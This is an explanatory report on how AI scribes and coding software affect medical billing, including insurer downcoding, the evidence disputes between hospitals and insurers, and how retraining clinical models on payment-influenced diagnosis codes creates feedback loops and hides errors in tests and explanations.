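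These results are weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026. The two models had about 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues note that larger or closed models may behave differently. Commercial claims of accuracy are much higher. GAO cites a developer whose software reportedly coded with more than 95% accuracy at a five-hospital health system and cut annual emergency department coding costs by over $1 million. But GAO found few independent studies of accuracy. A developer can define accuracy in several ways, and coding an emergency visit may be easier than finding every diagnosis in a long hospital stay.

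The human coders' lists served as the training examples, the basis for the reward and the answer key for the test. Suppose the coders assigned four codes and missed a fifth condition that the summary clearly supports. A model that finds three of the four, plus the fifth, has precision, recall and F1 of 75%. If it leaves out the fifth, precision rises to 100% and F1 to 86%. The reward therefore trains the model to repeat the coders' omission. If coders had routinely added an unsupported diagnosis, it would train the model to add that too. The reward formula contains no dollar amounts, but the coders chose the codes under rules that determine payment.

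### Office visits before and after scribes

Most of the evidence on how these tools affect billing comes from comparisons over time. Trilliant Health examined claims from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of ambient scribes. Among established patients, the share of office visits billed at the two highest of the five levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the system. Among new patients, it rose by 13 to 20 points and reached 80% at one system.

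These increases are large, but the study had no comparison group, and use of the scribes grew quickly only in the last two years of the period. The rules for visit levels also changed in 2021, partway through the period. Earlier work by Trilliant Health found that the second-highest level alone grew from 38.5% of established visits in physicians' offices in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023, so a similar rise at the six systems would be unsurprising even without scribes. The high-level share for established patients still rose in every diagnosis category between 2021 and 2024, after the rule change, but doctors may have needed time to adapt to the new rules.

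Trilliant Health argues that the tools probably corrected years of under-coding, and that fraud would have required a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. The second argument is weak because hospitals respond to the same payment rules and may buy similar software, so codes could become inflated in many places without coordination.

A study by A Jay Holmgren and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco is stronger because it compared physicians who adopted a scribe with colleagues who didn't. According to UCSF, it covered nearly 1.2 million outpatient encounters between January 2023 and April 2025 with 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters generated 5.8% more relative value units (the units Medicare uses to price a physician's services) a week than non-adopters. The difference was worth about $3,044 a year per physician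 at Medicare rates.

Adopters also saw 2.8% more patients. Dividing 1.058 by 1.028 gives an increase of about 2.9% in units per visit, which suggests that about half of the gain came from extra visits and half from more units per visit. The extra units could reflect additional services, more complete notes or inflated codes. Holmgren stresses that the study does not show how much came from services and how much from coding. The adopters were also volunteers at a single institution and may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

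Insurers denied the same proportion of claims from both groups. UCSF takes this as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards, but similar denial rates are weak evidence that the codes were right, because insurers pay many claims without reading the chart.

Vendors report larger gains. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with hospitals, insurers and developers, cites a vendor's case study in which a scribe brought in an extra $1,004 per clinician per month, about four times the UCSF figure. Part of the gap may arise because private insurers generally pay more than Medicare, but vendors also choose which customers to write about.

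### Hospital stays and postpartum anemia

The most disputed figures come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers. For its March 2026 report, Wennberg and colleagues analyzed claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for hospital stays in DRGs that pay more when a patient has complications. The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the others.

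Selecting hospitals by their growth guarantees that one group will grow faster, and some of the difference could be due to chance. The smallest hospitals in the study had only about 42 stays a quarter, so a quarterly share near 50% would have a typical random error of about 8 percentage points. But the fast-growing group's share rose fairly steadily over three years. If the difference were due to chance alone, most of the change would probably have appeared at the beginning and end of the period.

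Wennberg and colleagues then looked at anemia caused by blood loss around childbirth. They compared hospitals where this diagnosis had increased by more than 30% with the rest, using blood transfusions as a measure of treatment.

| | Anemia code, spring 2022 | Anemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
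| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The high-growth hospitals started with about half the other hospitals' rate of anemia codes, so some of the increase could be catching up. About half of the 8.3-point rise brought them level with the others, and the rest took them well above. Their anemia codes tripled, while transfusions rose by half from a very low base. These hospitals went from giving one transfusion for every five anemia codes to one for every ten.

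One Blue Cross plan audited maternity charts at a hospital system with some of the fastest growth in complex coding. The share of maternity admissions there with the anemia code had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is the report's best evidence that some codes were wrong, because the auditors read the charts. But the audit covered one extreme system, the insurer's own obstetrician took part, and the report doesn't give the number of charts or the criteria.

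To estimate the cost, Wennberg and colleagues held the mix of simple and complex stays at its earlier level and calculated what the later stays would then have cost. In simplified form,

extra spending = number of stays × rise in complex share × extra price of a complex stay

If the complex share of 1,000 stays rises from 50% to 55% and a complex stay costs $3,000 more than other stays, the calculation attributes $150,000 in extra spending to coding. It excludes general price increases but counts every additional complex stay as coding, even if some of those patients were sicker. By this method, coding accounted for about a fifth of the 9% rise in hospital spending per member between 2023 and 2024. In maternity care, it added an estimated $22 million over the study period.

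*New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release for this research, reports that an estimated $663 million in national spending on hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion on outpatient care "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding.

In September, the association published a second analysis, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). It reports that more intense coding of hospital stays cost Blue Cross plans an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. About 70% of that, $653 million, came from secondary diagnoses. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, codes for partial intestinal blockage rose 55% and codes for excess acid in the body rose 33% between early 2023 and late 2025. The plans cover more than 100 million people, so the total is less than $5 per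 member a year.

The association says that such diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", according to *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), a summary of the release by the news site Bot Mutiny. This makes them easy for software to find. A physician still has to confirm the diagnosis, but a program that drafts the query makes agreeing very easy.

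### Was AI the cause?

The UCSF researchers knew which physicians used a scribe, but the Blue Cross analyses rely on claims, which don't normally record whether software suggested a code. Wennberg and colleagues inferred the role of AI from timing, surveys of hospitals and the kinds of diagnoses that grew. They list press releases from health systems that bought the tools but don't report whether those systems had the fastest growth.

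| Evidence | Comparison | How AI use was established |
|---|---|---|
| Trilliant Health | Six systems over time | Public announcements |
| Holmgren and colleagues | Adopters and non-adopters | Known for each physician |
| Wennberg and colleagues | Fast-growing hospitals and the rest | Inferred |
| Blue Cross analysis of September 2026 | 2024–2025 and 2023 | Inferred |

Coding intensity was also rising before these tools existed. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study covering 2012 to 2016 and a federal review covering 2014 to 2019; both found growth in higher-paying hospital stays. Trilliant Health cites an estimate that upcoding of hospital stays cost an extra $14.6 billion in 2019. Consultants, staff training and older software could have continued that trend after 2022.

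The association is more cautious than some of the headlines. Luke Chalker, its senior vice president for data science, said that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI tools were playing a role, according to Bot Mutiny. His colleague Razia Hashmi asked why one of two similar hospitals would diverge from the other. She allowed for "an element of correct coding" but considered technology-assisted upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Divergence between similar hospitals is a good reason to suspect a change in coding practice, but new software is only one possible change.

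Some insurers reported more direct evidence at the Peterson Health Technology Institute workshop, where they described an immediate rise in coding intensity when hospitals switched the tools on. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, and its report gives no data to support their account. If the insurers published the adoption dates and billing claims, outsiders could compare each hospital with others that adopted the tools later.

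### Transfusion as a test of anemia

Blue Cross's argument assumes that sicker patients would have received more treatment. Cheryl Ericson, a nurse and documentation specialist at a consulting firm, disputes this in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*. Under the official guidelines, a hospital can report a secondary diagnosis if the condition required evaluation, treatment, diagnostic tests, closer nursing or a longer stay. A woman's condition can therefore qualify if her physician orders extra blood tests and monitoring, even without a transfusion. Ericson adds that the first treatment for heavy bleeding after birth is fluids and drugs that make the uterus contract.

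She is right that a missing transfusion doesn't make a code wrong. The trend is a better argument for Wennberg and colleagues, because transfusions should rise roughly in line with anemia if patients are getting sicker. But the trend could result from either better records or false ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new mothers have anemia from blood loss, and 10 of them need a transfusion. A hospital codes only the 40 worst cases at first and later codes all 100. Its coded anemia rate rises from 4% to 10%, while transfusions stay at 1%, and every code is correct. Another hospital starts with the same 40 codes but adds 60 for women who don't have anemia, and its claims look identical. Researchers would need hemoglobin results or a review of the charts to tell the two hospitals apart.

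Length of stay would be another useful check. Ericson explains that a condition originally qualified as a complication for payment if it would lengthen the stay by at least a day in at least 75% of patients. If the additional anemia cases were that serious, the women should have stayed longer. Claims include the dates of each stay, but Wennberg and colleagues report only transfusions.

Ericson concedes that some consulting companies have pushed the limits of what counts as this kind of anemia, and that some hospitals may over-report it. She wouldn't send a query about anemia if the patient had received only routine blood counts. A search program that flags any low hemoglobin would have a looser standard than hers.

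### Did earlier records undercount illness?

Vendors say their tools can correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). An expert on the hospitals' side likewise attributes the Blue Cross findings to more accurate records (HFMA, 2026). Evidence from the children's hospitals in Toronto and California independently supports this argument, since most admissions there with an abnormal laboratory result had no matching code. A program that reads every result could find many missing diagnoses, though some may be too minor to need a code.

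In its August 2026 fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity*, the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade group, calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It says hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is aging, chronic disease is more common and simpler cases have moved to outpatient care. It also points to changes in coding guidelines and to hospitals' legal duty to code correctly.

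Some of this is plausible for hospitals in general, but it doesn't explain the anemia figures well. Aging is unlikely to triple a diagnosis among new mothers in three years at some hospitals and barely change it at others. The association's main statistic is a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. It describes the index as a standard measure of how sick patients are, but the index is the average weight of a hospital's DRGs, so extra coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

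Even correct codes can lead to overpayment if prices were set when mild cases went uncoded, as in the earlier example from Medicare's private plans. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but that some "don't influence the patient's care" yet still raise payment, Bot Mutiny reports.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Blue Cross plans pay the hospitals, and vendors sell software by promising revenue. UCSF's researchers work for an institution that uses scribes and bills for the visits. According to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*, the insurer UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expects savings of about $400 million, partly from automating its billing.

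GAO, which has no such stake, considers the overall effect on spending uncertain. It says the tools could raise costs if they capture more diagnoses and services than people do. Some scribes may not keep the recording or transcript, which makes it harder to check a note against the visit. Trilliant Health argues that insurers could settle the question by auditing these records, though they can do this only where the records still exist.

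Hughes (2026), in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*, reports that Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term before saving money in the long term.

### Insurers' automated downcoding

Some insurers have responded with software that downcodes claims, which means paying for a less complex service or condition than the one on the claim. The Peterson Health Technology Institute describes programs that look for unusually frequent high-level visits, compare doctors with peers who treat similar patients, and automatically reduce the payment. The methods vary among insurers, few have documented them well, and nobody yet knows how they affect total spending.

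The two sides disagree about what these programs examine. The institute describes algorithms targeting codes that appear inconsistent with the clinical documentation. The American Hospital Association says that insurers often cut payments without reviewing the documentation, and that many reverse the cut when the hospital appeals. It also accuses insurers of wanting their members to look sicker when Medicare is paying the insurer and healthier when a hospital is billing the insurer.

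Comparing providers with their peers can reveal unusual billing, but it can't show whether a particular visit was complex. Insurers that use this method face the same problem as Medicare's auditors, who have to distinguish exaggerated billing from billing for sicker patients.

Broad payment cuts can also penalize doctors who never used AI. Suppose two practices have identical patients and see 100 each. The insurer pays $130 for a high-level visit and $90 for any other, and both practices initially bill 40 visits at the high level. One then buys an AI scribe and bills 60 at that level. To bring its total spending back down, the insurer takes $8 off every high-level visit at both practices.

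| | Practice with a scribe | Practice without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scribe | $10,600 | $10,600 |
| After the scribe | $11,400 | $10,600 |
| After the price cut | $10,920 | $10,280 |

The insurer spends the same as at the start, but $320 has moved from the practice without a scribe to the practice with one. The institute warns of this effect and notes that the hospitals without such tools tend to be small, rural or independent. A cut aimed at sudden increases in coding would fall mostly on the practice with the scribe, but it would also hit any practice that had previously under-coded and was now recording its visits correctly.

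Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn downcoding policies after doctors opposed them and state regulators scrutinized them. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

### How both sides optimize the same codes

Consider a hospital deciding whether a doubtful code is worth submitting. Write *g* for the extra payment, *d* for the chance that the insurer rejects the code, and *k* for the cost of dealing with a rejection. On money alone, the code is worth

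*g* × (1 − *d*) − *k* × *d*

With an extra payment of $2,060 and a cost of $100, the hospital makes money unless the insurer rejects more than 95% of such codes. Rejections alone are therefore a weak deterrent. The risk of a fraud penalty is a stronger deterrent, but that risk is small if the chart contains a signed statement that supports the code.

The insurer can do a similar calculation. If a rejection stands with probability *r* and each review costs *c*, rejecting the code saves *r* × *g* − *c* on average. An automated review costs very little, so rejecting correct codes can also be profitable if hospitals don't appeal often enough. In both calculations, the patient's actual condition matters only by changing the chance that the insurer rejects the code or that the rejection stands.

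Hospitals and insurers then each have a reason to adapt to the other's software. If an insurer rejects anemia codes for women who had no transfusion, a hospital's program can prompt physicians to document the monitoring that the guidelines also accept. If the insurer starts checking for monitoring, the program can prompt them for more detail. The notes get longer and fit the insurer's rules better, whether or not the women's care has changed. At the Peterson workshop, several participants described "bot wars" of this kind over prior authorization, in which insurers decide in advance whether to cover a treatment.

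Patients may pay for this even if neither side gains. A higher visit level can raise their share of the bill, and insurers raise premiums when they expect heavier billing. In a survey of actuaries at 27 health plans, AI tools that raise providers' revenue ranked as the leading driver of higher costs for 2027 (AJMC, 2026). Actuaries help set premiums, so their forecast can affect prices before anyone has measured the tools' actual effect.

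The workshop report proposes requiring hospitals to disclose when AI has helped produce a code. This information was missing from the Blue Cross analyses, and it would let researchers compare codes produced with and without the software at the same hospital. Participants also generally supported lowering the prices of services whose coding has become more intense. This would limit spending, but uniform cuts would have the same drawback as in the two-practice example.

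Payment disputes also don't necessarily correct the patient's record. When an insurer downcodes a claim, it pays less, but the diagnosis may stay in the hospital's chart. According to Bot Mutiny, Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that automates health care administration, told CNBC she worries about this because people may trust AI-generated information too much once it is in a medical record.

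## Retraining models on records that payment has changed

A diagnosis that stays in a hospital's records after a payment dispute ends can become training data. Developers retrain clinical models on recent records because patients, treatments and documentation change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Over six simulated years, the model's mean AUROC was higher with retraining every six months (0.893) than without retraining (0.875). But a retrained model also learns any changes in coding that payment has caused.

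Suppose a hospital starts using a program that finds uncoded low sodium, and more stays get the code. A year later, a developer uses the codes as labels to retrain a model that predicts low sodium at admission. The new version gives higher scores because more of its training records have the code. If the chart displays the scores, physicians have another reason to write "hyponatremia", and the next year's records contain still more of these codes. A new payment rule could start the same loop without a search program.

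### Predictions that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The displayed sodium score is performative because it affects who gets the code. A payment rule also changes the data, but it would do so even if nobody used the model, so there is no feedback loop unless the model's output also affects coding.

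Write θ for the model's internal numbers and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use that model. *Z* is one patient's inputs and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. The model's performative risk is its average loss on data it has influenced:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*Z*; θ), with *Z* drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary training, the data are the same whichever model the developer chooses. Here the choice of model also determines the data, so a developer could lower the performative risk either by predicting outcomes better or by making outcomes easier to predict. A model that led coders to follow its suggestions exactly would have a very low risk, even if the suggestions were wrong.

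Retraining fits each new version of a model to the data that arose under the previous version. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data that arises under it returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes a simpler case that shows what a stable model may have learned. For patients with the same inputs,

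average outcome = α*f* + β*h*

Here α*f* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, *h* is the current model's prediction, and β measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. With squared error as the loss, each new version predicts the average outcome under the version before it. If β is between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at

α*f* / (1 − β)

Suppose 6% of a group of patients would get the sodium code if there were no model, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to that rate. The first version predicts 6%. Once physicians see its scores, 8.4% of patients get the code, so the second version predicts 8.4%. The third predicts about 9.4%, and the predictions eventually settle at 10%. By then, 10% of patients get the code, so the model is perfectly calibrated to the codes, although it caused 4 of those 10 percentage points.

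The ranking of patients can change too. If physicians on one ward follow the scores closely (β = 0.5) and those on another mostly ignore them (β = 0.2), the predictions settle at 12% on the first ward and 7.5% on the second, even though patients on both would have had the same 6% rate without the model.

Hardt also shows how to calculate β from three consecutive versions of a model. In the example, predictions rose by 2.4 points and then by 0.96, and dividing the second rise by the first gives 0.4. This works only if nothing else changes the outcome between versions, but Medicare revises its payment rules every year. Even a correct β would not be enough to work out how many patients are ill, because the 6% already reflects coders' habits and payment incentives.

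### How false codes can pass a test

In this invented example, a hospital retrains a model after each of three rounds of 1,000 patients. In every round, 100 patients are ill, and coders give 50 of them the code for the illness. The share of healthy patients who get the code rises from 1% to 3% to 5%, because of a payment rule, a coding tool or the model's own scores.

| Round | Ill patients with the code | Healthy patients with the code | Coded prevalence | Share of coded patients who are ill |
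|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 9 | 5.9% | 85% |
| 2 | 50 | 27 | 7.7% | 65% |
| 3 | 50 | 45 | 9.5% | 53% |

Coders find no more of the ill patients than before, and by the third round nearly half of the coded patients are healthy. The records still appear to be improving because the coded prevalence gets closer to the true 10%.

Suppose each round's model predicts perfectly who will get the code. Its sensitivity, positive predictive value and AUROC are then perfect when calculated against that round's codes. But the model misses half of the ill patients in every round, and the number of healthy patients it flags as ill rises from 9 to 45. An AUROC calculated against illness would fall only from 0.745 to 0.725, because 45 is a small share of the 900 healthy patients.

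Comparing the new model with the old one can lead the developer to choose the worse model. If the first version still flags the same kinds of patients in the third round, it finds only 59 of the 95 coded patients, a sensitivity of 62%. The developer would probably conclude that the first version is out of date, but its replacement would find the same number of ill patients and raise five times as many false alarms.

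The perfect scores against the codes depend on the false codes following a pattern, as they would if software suggested the code for everyone with a certain laboratory result. If healthy patients got the code at random, the scores would fall and reveal a problem. By the earlier formula for random errors, a model with an AUROC of 0.90 against illness would score 0.82 against the codes in the first round and 0.69 in the third.

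### When better documentation improves the labels

Now suppose the share of healthy patients with the code stays at 1%, while coders record 50, then 70, then 90 of the 100 ill patients. The coded prevalence rises from 5.9% to 7.9% to 9.9%, almost the same trend as before, but this time the share of coded patients who are ill also rises, from 85% to 89% to 91%. The developer should retrain, because the first version learned from records that missed half the cases.

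As with the anemia codes in the earlier two-hospital example, counts alone cannot show which change has happened, and both may happen in a real hospital. Two 2015 studies compared trends in codes for sepsis and organ failure with clinical data from the same hospitals.

### Organ failure and sepsis codes over time

*Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* (Rhee, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) examines 191,695 stays with a suspected infection at two Boston hospitals from 2005 to 2013. It compares codes for seven kinds of organ failure with clinical criteria that stayed the same throughout. Stays with at least one of the codes rose from 575 to 885 per 10,000 admissions, while stays that met the clinical criteria rose only from 896 to 952.

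Kidney failure codes changed the most. Their sensitivity rose from 59.3% to 87.5%, but the share of coded patients who met the criteria fell from 65.2% to 41.5%. Multiplying the number of codes in each period by that share shows how much of the growth came from patients who met the criteria.

| Stays with suspected infection, per 10,000 admissions | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Met the criteria for kidney failure | 354 | 260 |
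| Had a kidney failure code | 322 | 547 |
| Had the code and met the criteria | 210 | 227 |
| Had the code but did not meet the criteria | 112 | 320 |

More than 90% of the added codes went to patients who did not meet the criteria. Those codes may still have been correct, because the researchers had deliberately set strict criteria. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear, had to reach at least 2.0 mg/dL and 1.5 times the patient's baseline. In 2007, an expert group published a definition of kidney injury that included a creatinine rise of only 0.3 mg/dL. Doctors may therefore have started to diagnose mild injuries that they would not have diagnosed in 2005.

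Still, the meaning of the label changed. The average rise in creatinine among coded patients fell from 1.99 to 1.49 mg/dL, so a model trained on the 2013 codes would have learned to predict a milder condition than one trained on the 2005 codes. Hospital mortality fell from 17.9% to 14.7% among patients with any of the organ failure codes, but stayed at about 14% among those who met the clinical criteria. A model retrained on the codes could learn that organ failure had become less deadly, although coders had mainly added milder cases.

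Payment probably contributed to the rise in the codes' sensitivity. Medicare introduced its current severity-based DRGs during the study, and Rhee and colleagues point out that this gave hospitals a strong reason to document complications. Only the codes for low platelets did not become more sensitive, perhaps because Medicare did not class that condition as a major complication. This is some evidence that payment mattered, but it is one exception among seven conditions, and the study had no comparison group of hospitals with different payment rules.

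Thomas, Jafarzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding*, studied 62,261 admissions to a St. Louis hospital from 2008 to 2012. Sepsis codes increased by 9.7% a year, while clinically defined sepsis, which required signs of inflammation and bacteria in the blood, fell by 5.7% a year. The average number of diagnosis codes per admission grew by 16.6% a year, so coding increased well beyond sepsis.

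Thomas and colleagues suspect that physicians and coders were recording sepsis more accurately, which would have improved the labels. The death rate among coded patients gives this some support, because it did not change significantly and should have fallen if the hospital had mostly added mild cases. But the estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from a 7.5% fall to a 7.0% rise per year. The clinical definition also missed sepsis without bacteria in the blood, so it cannot show how many of the added codes were correct.

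### Coding drift

Changes like these can make a model less accurate over time. In *Model selection meets clinical semantics*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) call this problem coding drift and attribute it to new clinical guidelines, hospital policies, coder training and efforts to optimize billing. Their model reads discharge summaries from a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, and proposes diagnosis codes.

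The model had an F1 score of 0.802 on records from 2019 to 2021, the period of its training data, and 0.779 on records from the same hospital in late 2024. Its score at another Taiwanese hospital was 0.636, so differences between the hospitals affected performance far more than the passage of time at the first one. The study did not measure how much of the small decline over time came from billing.

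By late 2024, the Kaohsiung hospital had also introduced an earlier prototype from the same research group into routine coding. If the coders accepted its suggestions, some codes in the new records came from a similar model, and testing against those records could hide some of the drift. Retraining on them would also train the model on codes that its predecessor had suggested. Dai and colleagues used the records only for testing and did not report how often coders followed the prototype.

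### Models retrained on data they influenced

Most research on medical feedback loops is about treatment, not billing. For example, a model flags a patient as at risk of dying, doctors intervene, and the patient survives. The record then links a dangerous set of symptoms to a good outcome, and a model retrained on it may learn that those symptoms are safe.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated retraining a model on records that its own use had changed, in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*. They divided intensive care records from Boston and New York into ten periods, trained a model on one period, simulated its use in the next, and then retrained it. In one simulation, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for 5% of the patients whom the model had correctly flagged. After one retraining, the AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82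 when the model had no influence on the records. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44.

Prevented deaths caused only part of this decline. The researchers also simulated staff neglecting some patients with low scores, by changing survival to death for 1% of those whom the model had correctly rated as low risk. Neither marking the patients whose care the model had affected nor removing them from the training data fully restored the model's performance.

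One model can also affect the data for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, and trained a separate model to predict death. When the simulated doctors prevented half of the kidney injuries that the first model had correctly predicted, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data became survivals, and that model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.83. Billing software could have a similar effect, because any code it adds enters the training data of every model that uses that code. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a summary of the study, recommends that health systems track the patients whose care a prediction has influenced.

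Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) based their simulations in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* on CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented the predicted outcome, and a rate of about 10% fitted best. When they simulated retraining, the AUROC changed by less than 2% each time, but the effects accumulated. Each change was much smaller than the 9.5% fall in the Boston simulation, even though the assumed rate of prevention was higher, so the size of the damage depends on the setting and the assumptions.

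Neither result can serve as an estimate for billing, because successful treatment removes bad outcomes from the data, whereas payment incentives usually add diagnoses. The billing loop is closer to a positive feedback loop, in which a prediction helps to make itself come true. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of loop in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* with a hypothetical example. A model gives a stem cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves a machine that oxygenates the blood for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient does not get it and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients.

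In that example, the patient's death is real even though the model helped cause it. With billing, a prediction can lead to a recorded diagnosis without any change in the patient, so the loop can continue even if the patient never has the recorded condition.

### What has been observed in practice

No known study has observed the entire loop in a deployed clinical model. Such a study would have to show that payment changed the codes, that a developer retrained a model on them, and that the new version's output changed later coding. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that feedback loops in which models amplify existing biases had appeared in predictive policing but not yet in health care. Researchers have since documented parts of the process, mostly in separate places.

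One real example of an updated model is SPARRA, a national score in Scotland that estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors could see version 3 of the score while the health service was collecting the data for version 4. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) warns that doctors may have used the older score to prevent admissions, which would make some dangerous conditions look safer in the new training data.

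Suppose version 3 gives a patient a 40% risk, and extra care lowers the risk to 20%. Version 4 learns that such patients have a 20% risk. If it replaces version 3, doctors may stop providing the extra care, and the risk will return to 40%. A third round of training would then raise the score again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues) shows that repeated updating can leave scores alternating between two values. For SPARRA, the researchers proposed showing doctors the higher of the two versions' scores, which would slightly reduce accuracy but avoid underestimating these patients' risk. They did not measure how much version 3 had changed the data, and the suspected cause of any change was preventive care, not payment.

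Other studies of deployed systems leave out retraining. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months, but none of the models changed during that time. The Kaohsiung researchers did not retrain their model on the newer records either.

The lack of an observed case is only weak evidence that such loops are rare. A test against codes can miss a loop, and *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep its measured accuracy after deployment while its use harms patients. Developers also have little obligation to look for these loops. TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, does not require researchers to report how a model's predictions and the treatment that follows might affect its later performance, according to Balcarcel and colleagues.

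## What explanations and reports can express

When a test against codes misses a fault in a model, a hospital might still hope to find it in the explanations for the model's scores. Many clinical models display an explanation beside each score, usually a short list of the inputs that mattered most. If the inputs are diagnosis codes, the explanation is a list of diagnosis codes. Insurers and regulators also report refusals and device failures in standard categories, which limit what the reports can convey about an AI system.

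### Dividing a score among codes

The usual way to produce such a list is feature attribution. It starts from the average prediction for all patients and divides the difference between that average and one patient's prediction among the inputs. In a model that simply adds points for each code, the division is

contribution of a code = *w* × (*x* − average of *x*)

Here *w* is the number of points for the code, and *x* is 1 if the patient's record contains the code and 0 if not. The average of *x* is the share of patients whose records contain the code.

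Suppose a model predicts the risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. It starts at 8%, adds points for three codes, and predicts 11% on average. For the 74-year-old woman with pneumonia and low sodium, it predicts 18%.

| Code | Points | Share of patients with the code | In her record | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 4 | 10% | Yes | +3.6 |
| Low sodium | 6 | 10% | Yes | +5.4 |
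| Heart failure | 10 | 20% | No | −2.0 |

The contributions add up to 7 points, the difference between 18% and 11%. Heart failure contributes negatively because she lacks a code that a fifth of patients have.

In many models, the effect of one input can depend on the others. If two codes raise the risk by 10 points together but by nothing separately, there is no obvious way to divide the 10 points between them. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, averages how much the prediction changes when each input is added, across every order in which the inputs could be added. This gives each of the two codes 5 points.

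### What a faithful explanation can hide

Now suppose the physician wrote only "Na 128, recheck tomorrow", so the coder left out the low sodium. The woman's predicted risk falls to 12%, and the contribution of low sodium changes from +5.4 to −0.6. The absence of low sodium is now listed as a reason for her lower risk, although her blood test showed that she had it. The arithmetic is correct, because the model did treat her as a patient with normal sodium. If she is likely to return because she lives alone, the list can't show that, because attribution divides a score among the model's inputs and living alone isn't one of them.

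Attribution also can't show whether a code raises a prediction because of the illness itself or because patients with the code have more contact with care. Suppose a harmless skin condition has no effect on whether patients return to hospital. Of 1,000 patients who see doctors often, 40% have a code for it and 20% return. Of 1,000 who rarely see a doctor, 10% have the code and 10% return. Overall, 18% of patients with the code return, compared with 14% of those without it. A model whose only input is this code will give it 4 points, the same as pneumonia in the example above. An attribution method will correctly report those points, and a clinician may conclude that the skin condition is dangerous. Real models can have the same problem, as Delphi-2M's septicemia predictions showed.

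The contributions also don't show whether the model has the right target, because they add up to the score whatever it measures. For a score trained on cost, an attribution could account for every dollar of the difference between two patients' predictions without showing that the patients were equally ill. A careful reader might suspect a problem if past spending ranked high. Lists of influential codes helped expose leakage in the models of hospital deaths, but a faulty label is harder to spot this way because it isn't one of the inputs.

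Clinicians can, however, read explanations in codes quickly. *Dynamically Extracting Outcome-Specific Problem Lists from Clinical Notes with Guided Multi-Headed Attention* (Lovelace, Hurley and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for intensive care patients. The model uses the notes written before a patient leaves intensive care to score each possible diagnosis or procedure code, then combines the scores to predict death or readmission. Clinicians see a list of medical problems, each with its importance to the prediction. Because the scores come from the notes, the model can run before coders have assigned any codes. Its AUROC was 0.869 for death in hospital after intensive care, and medical experts rated its lists as more useful than those of a strong comparison model.

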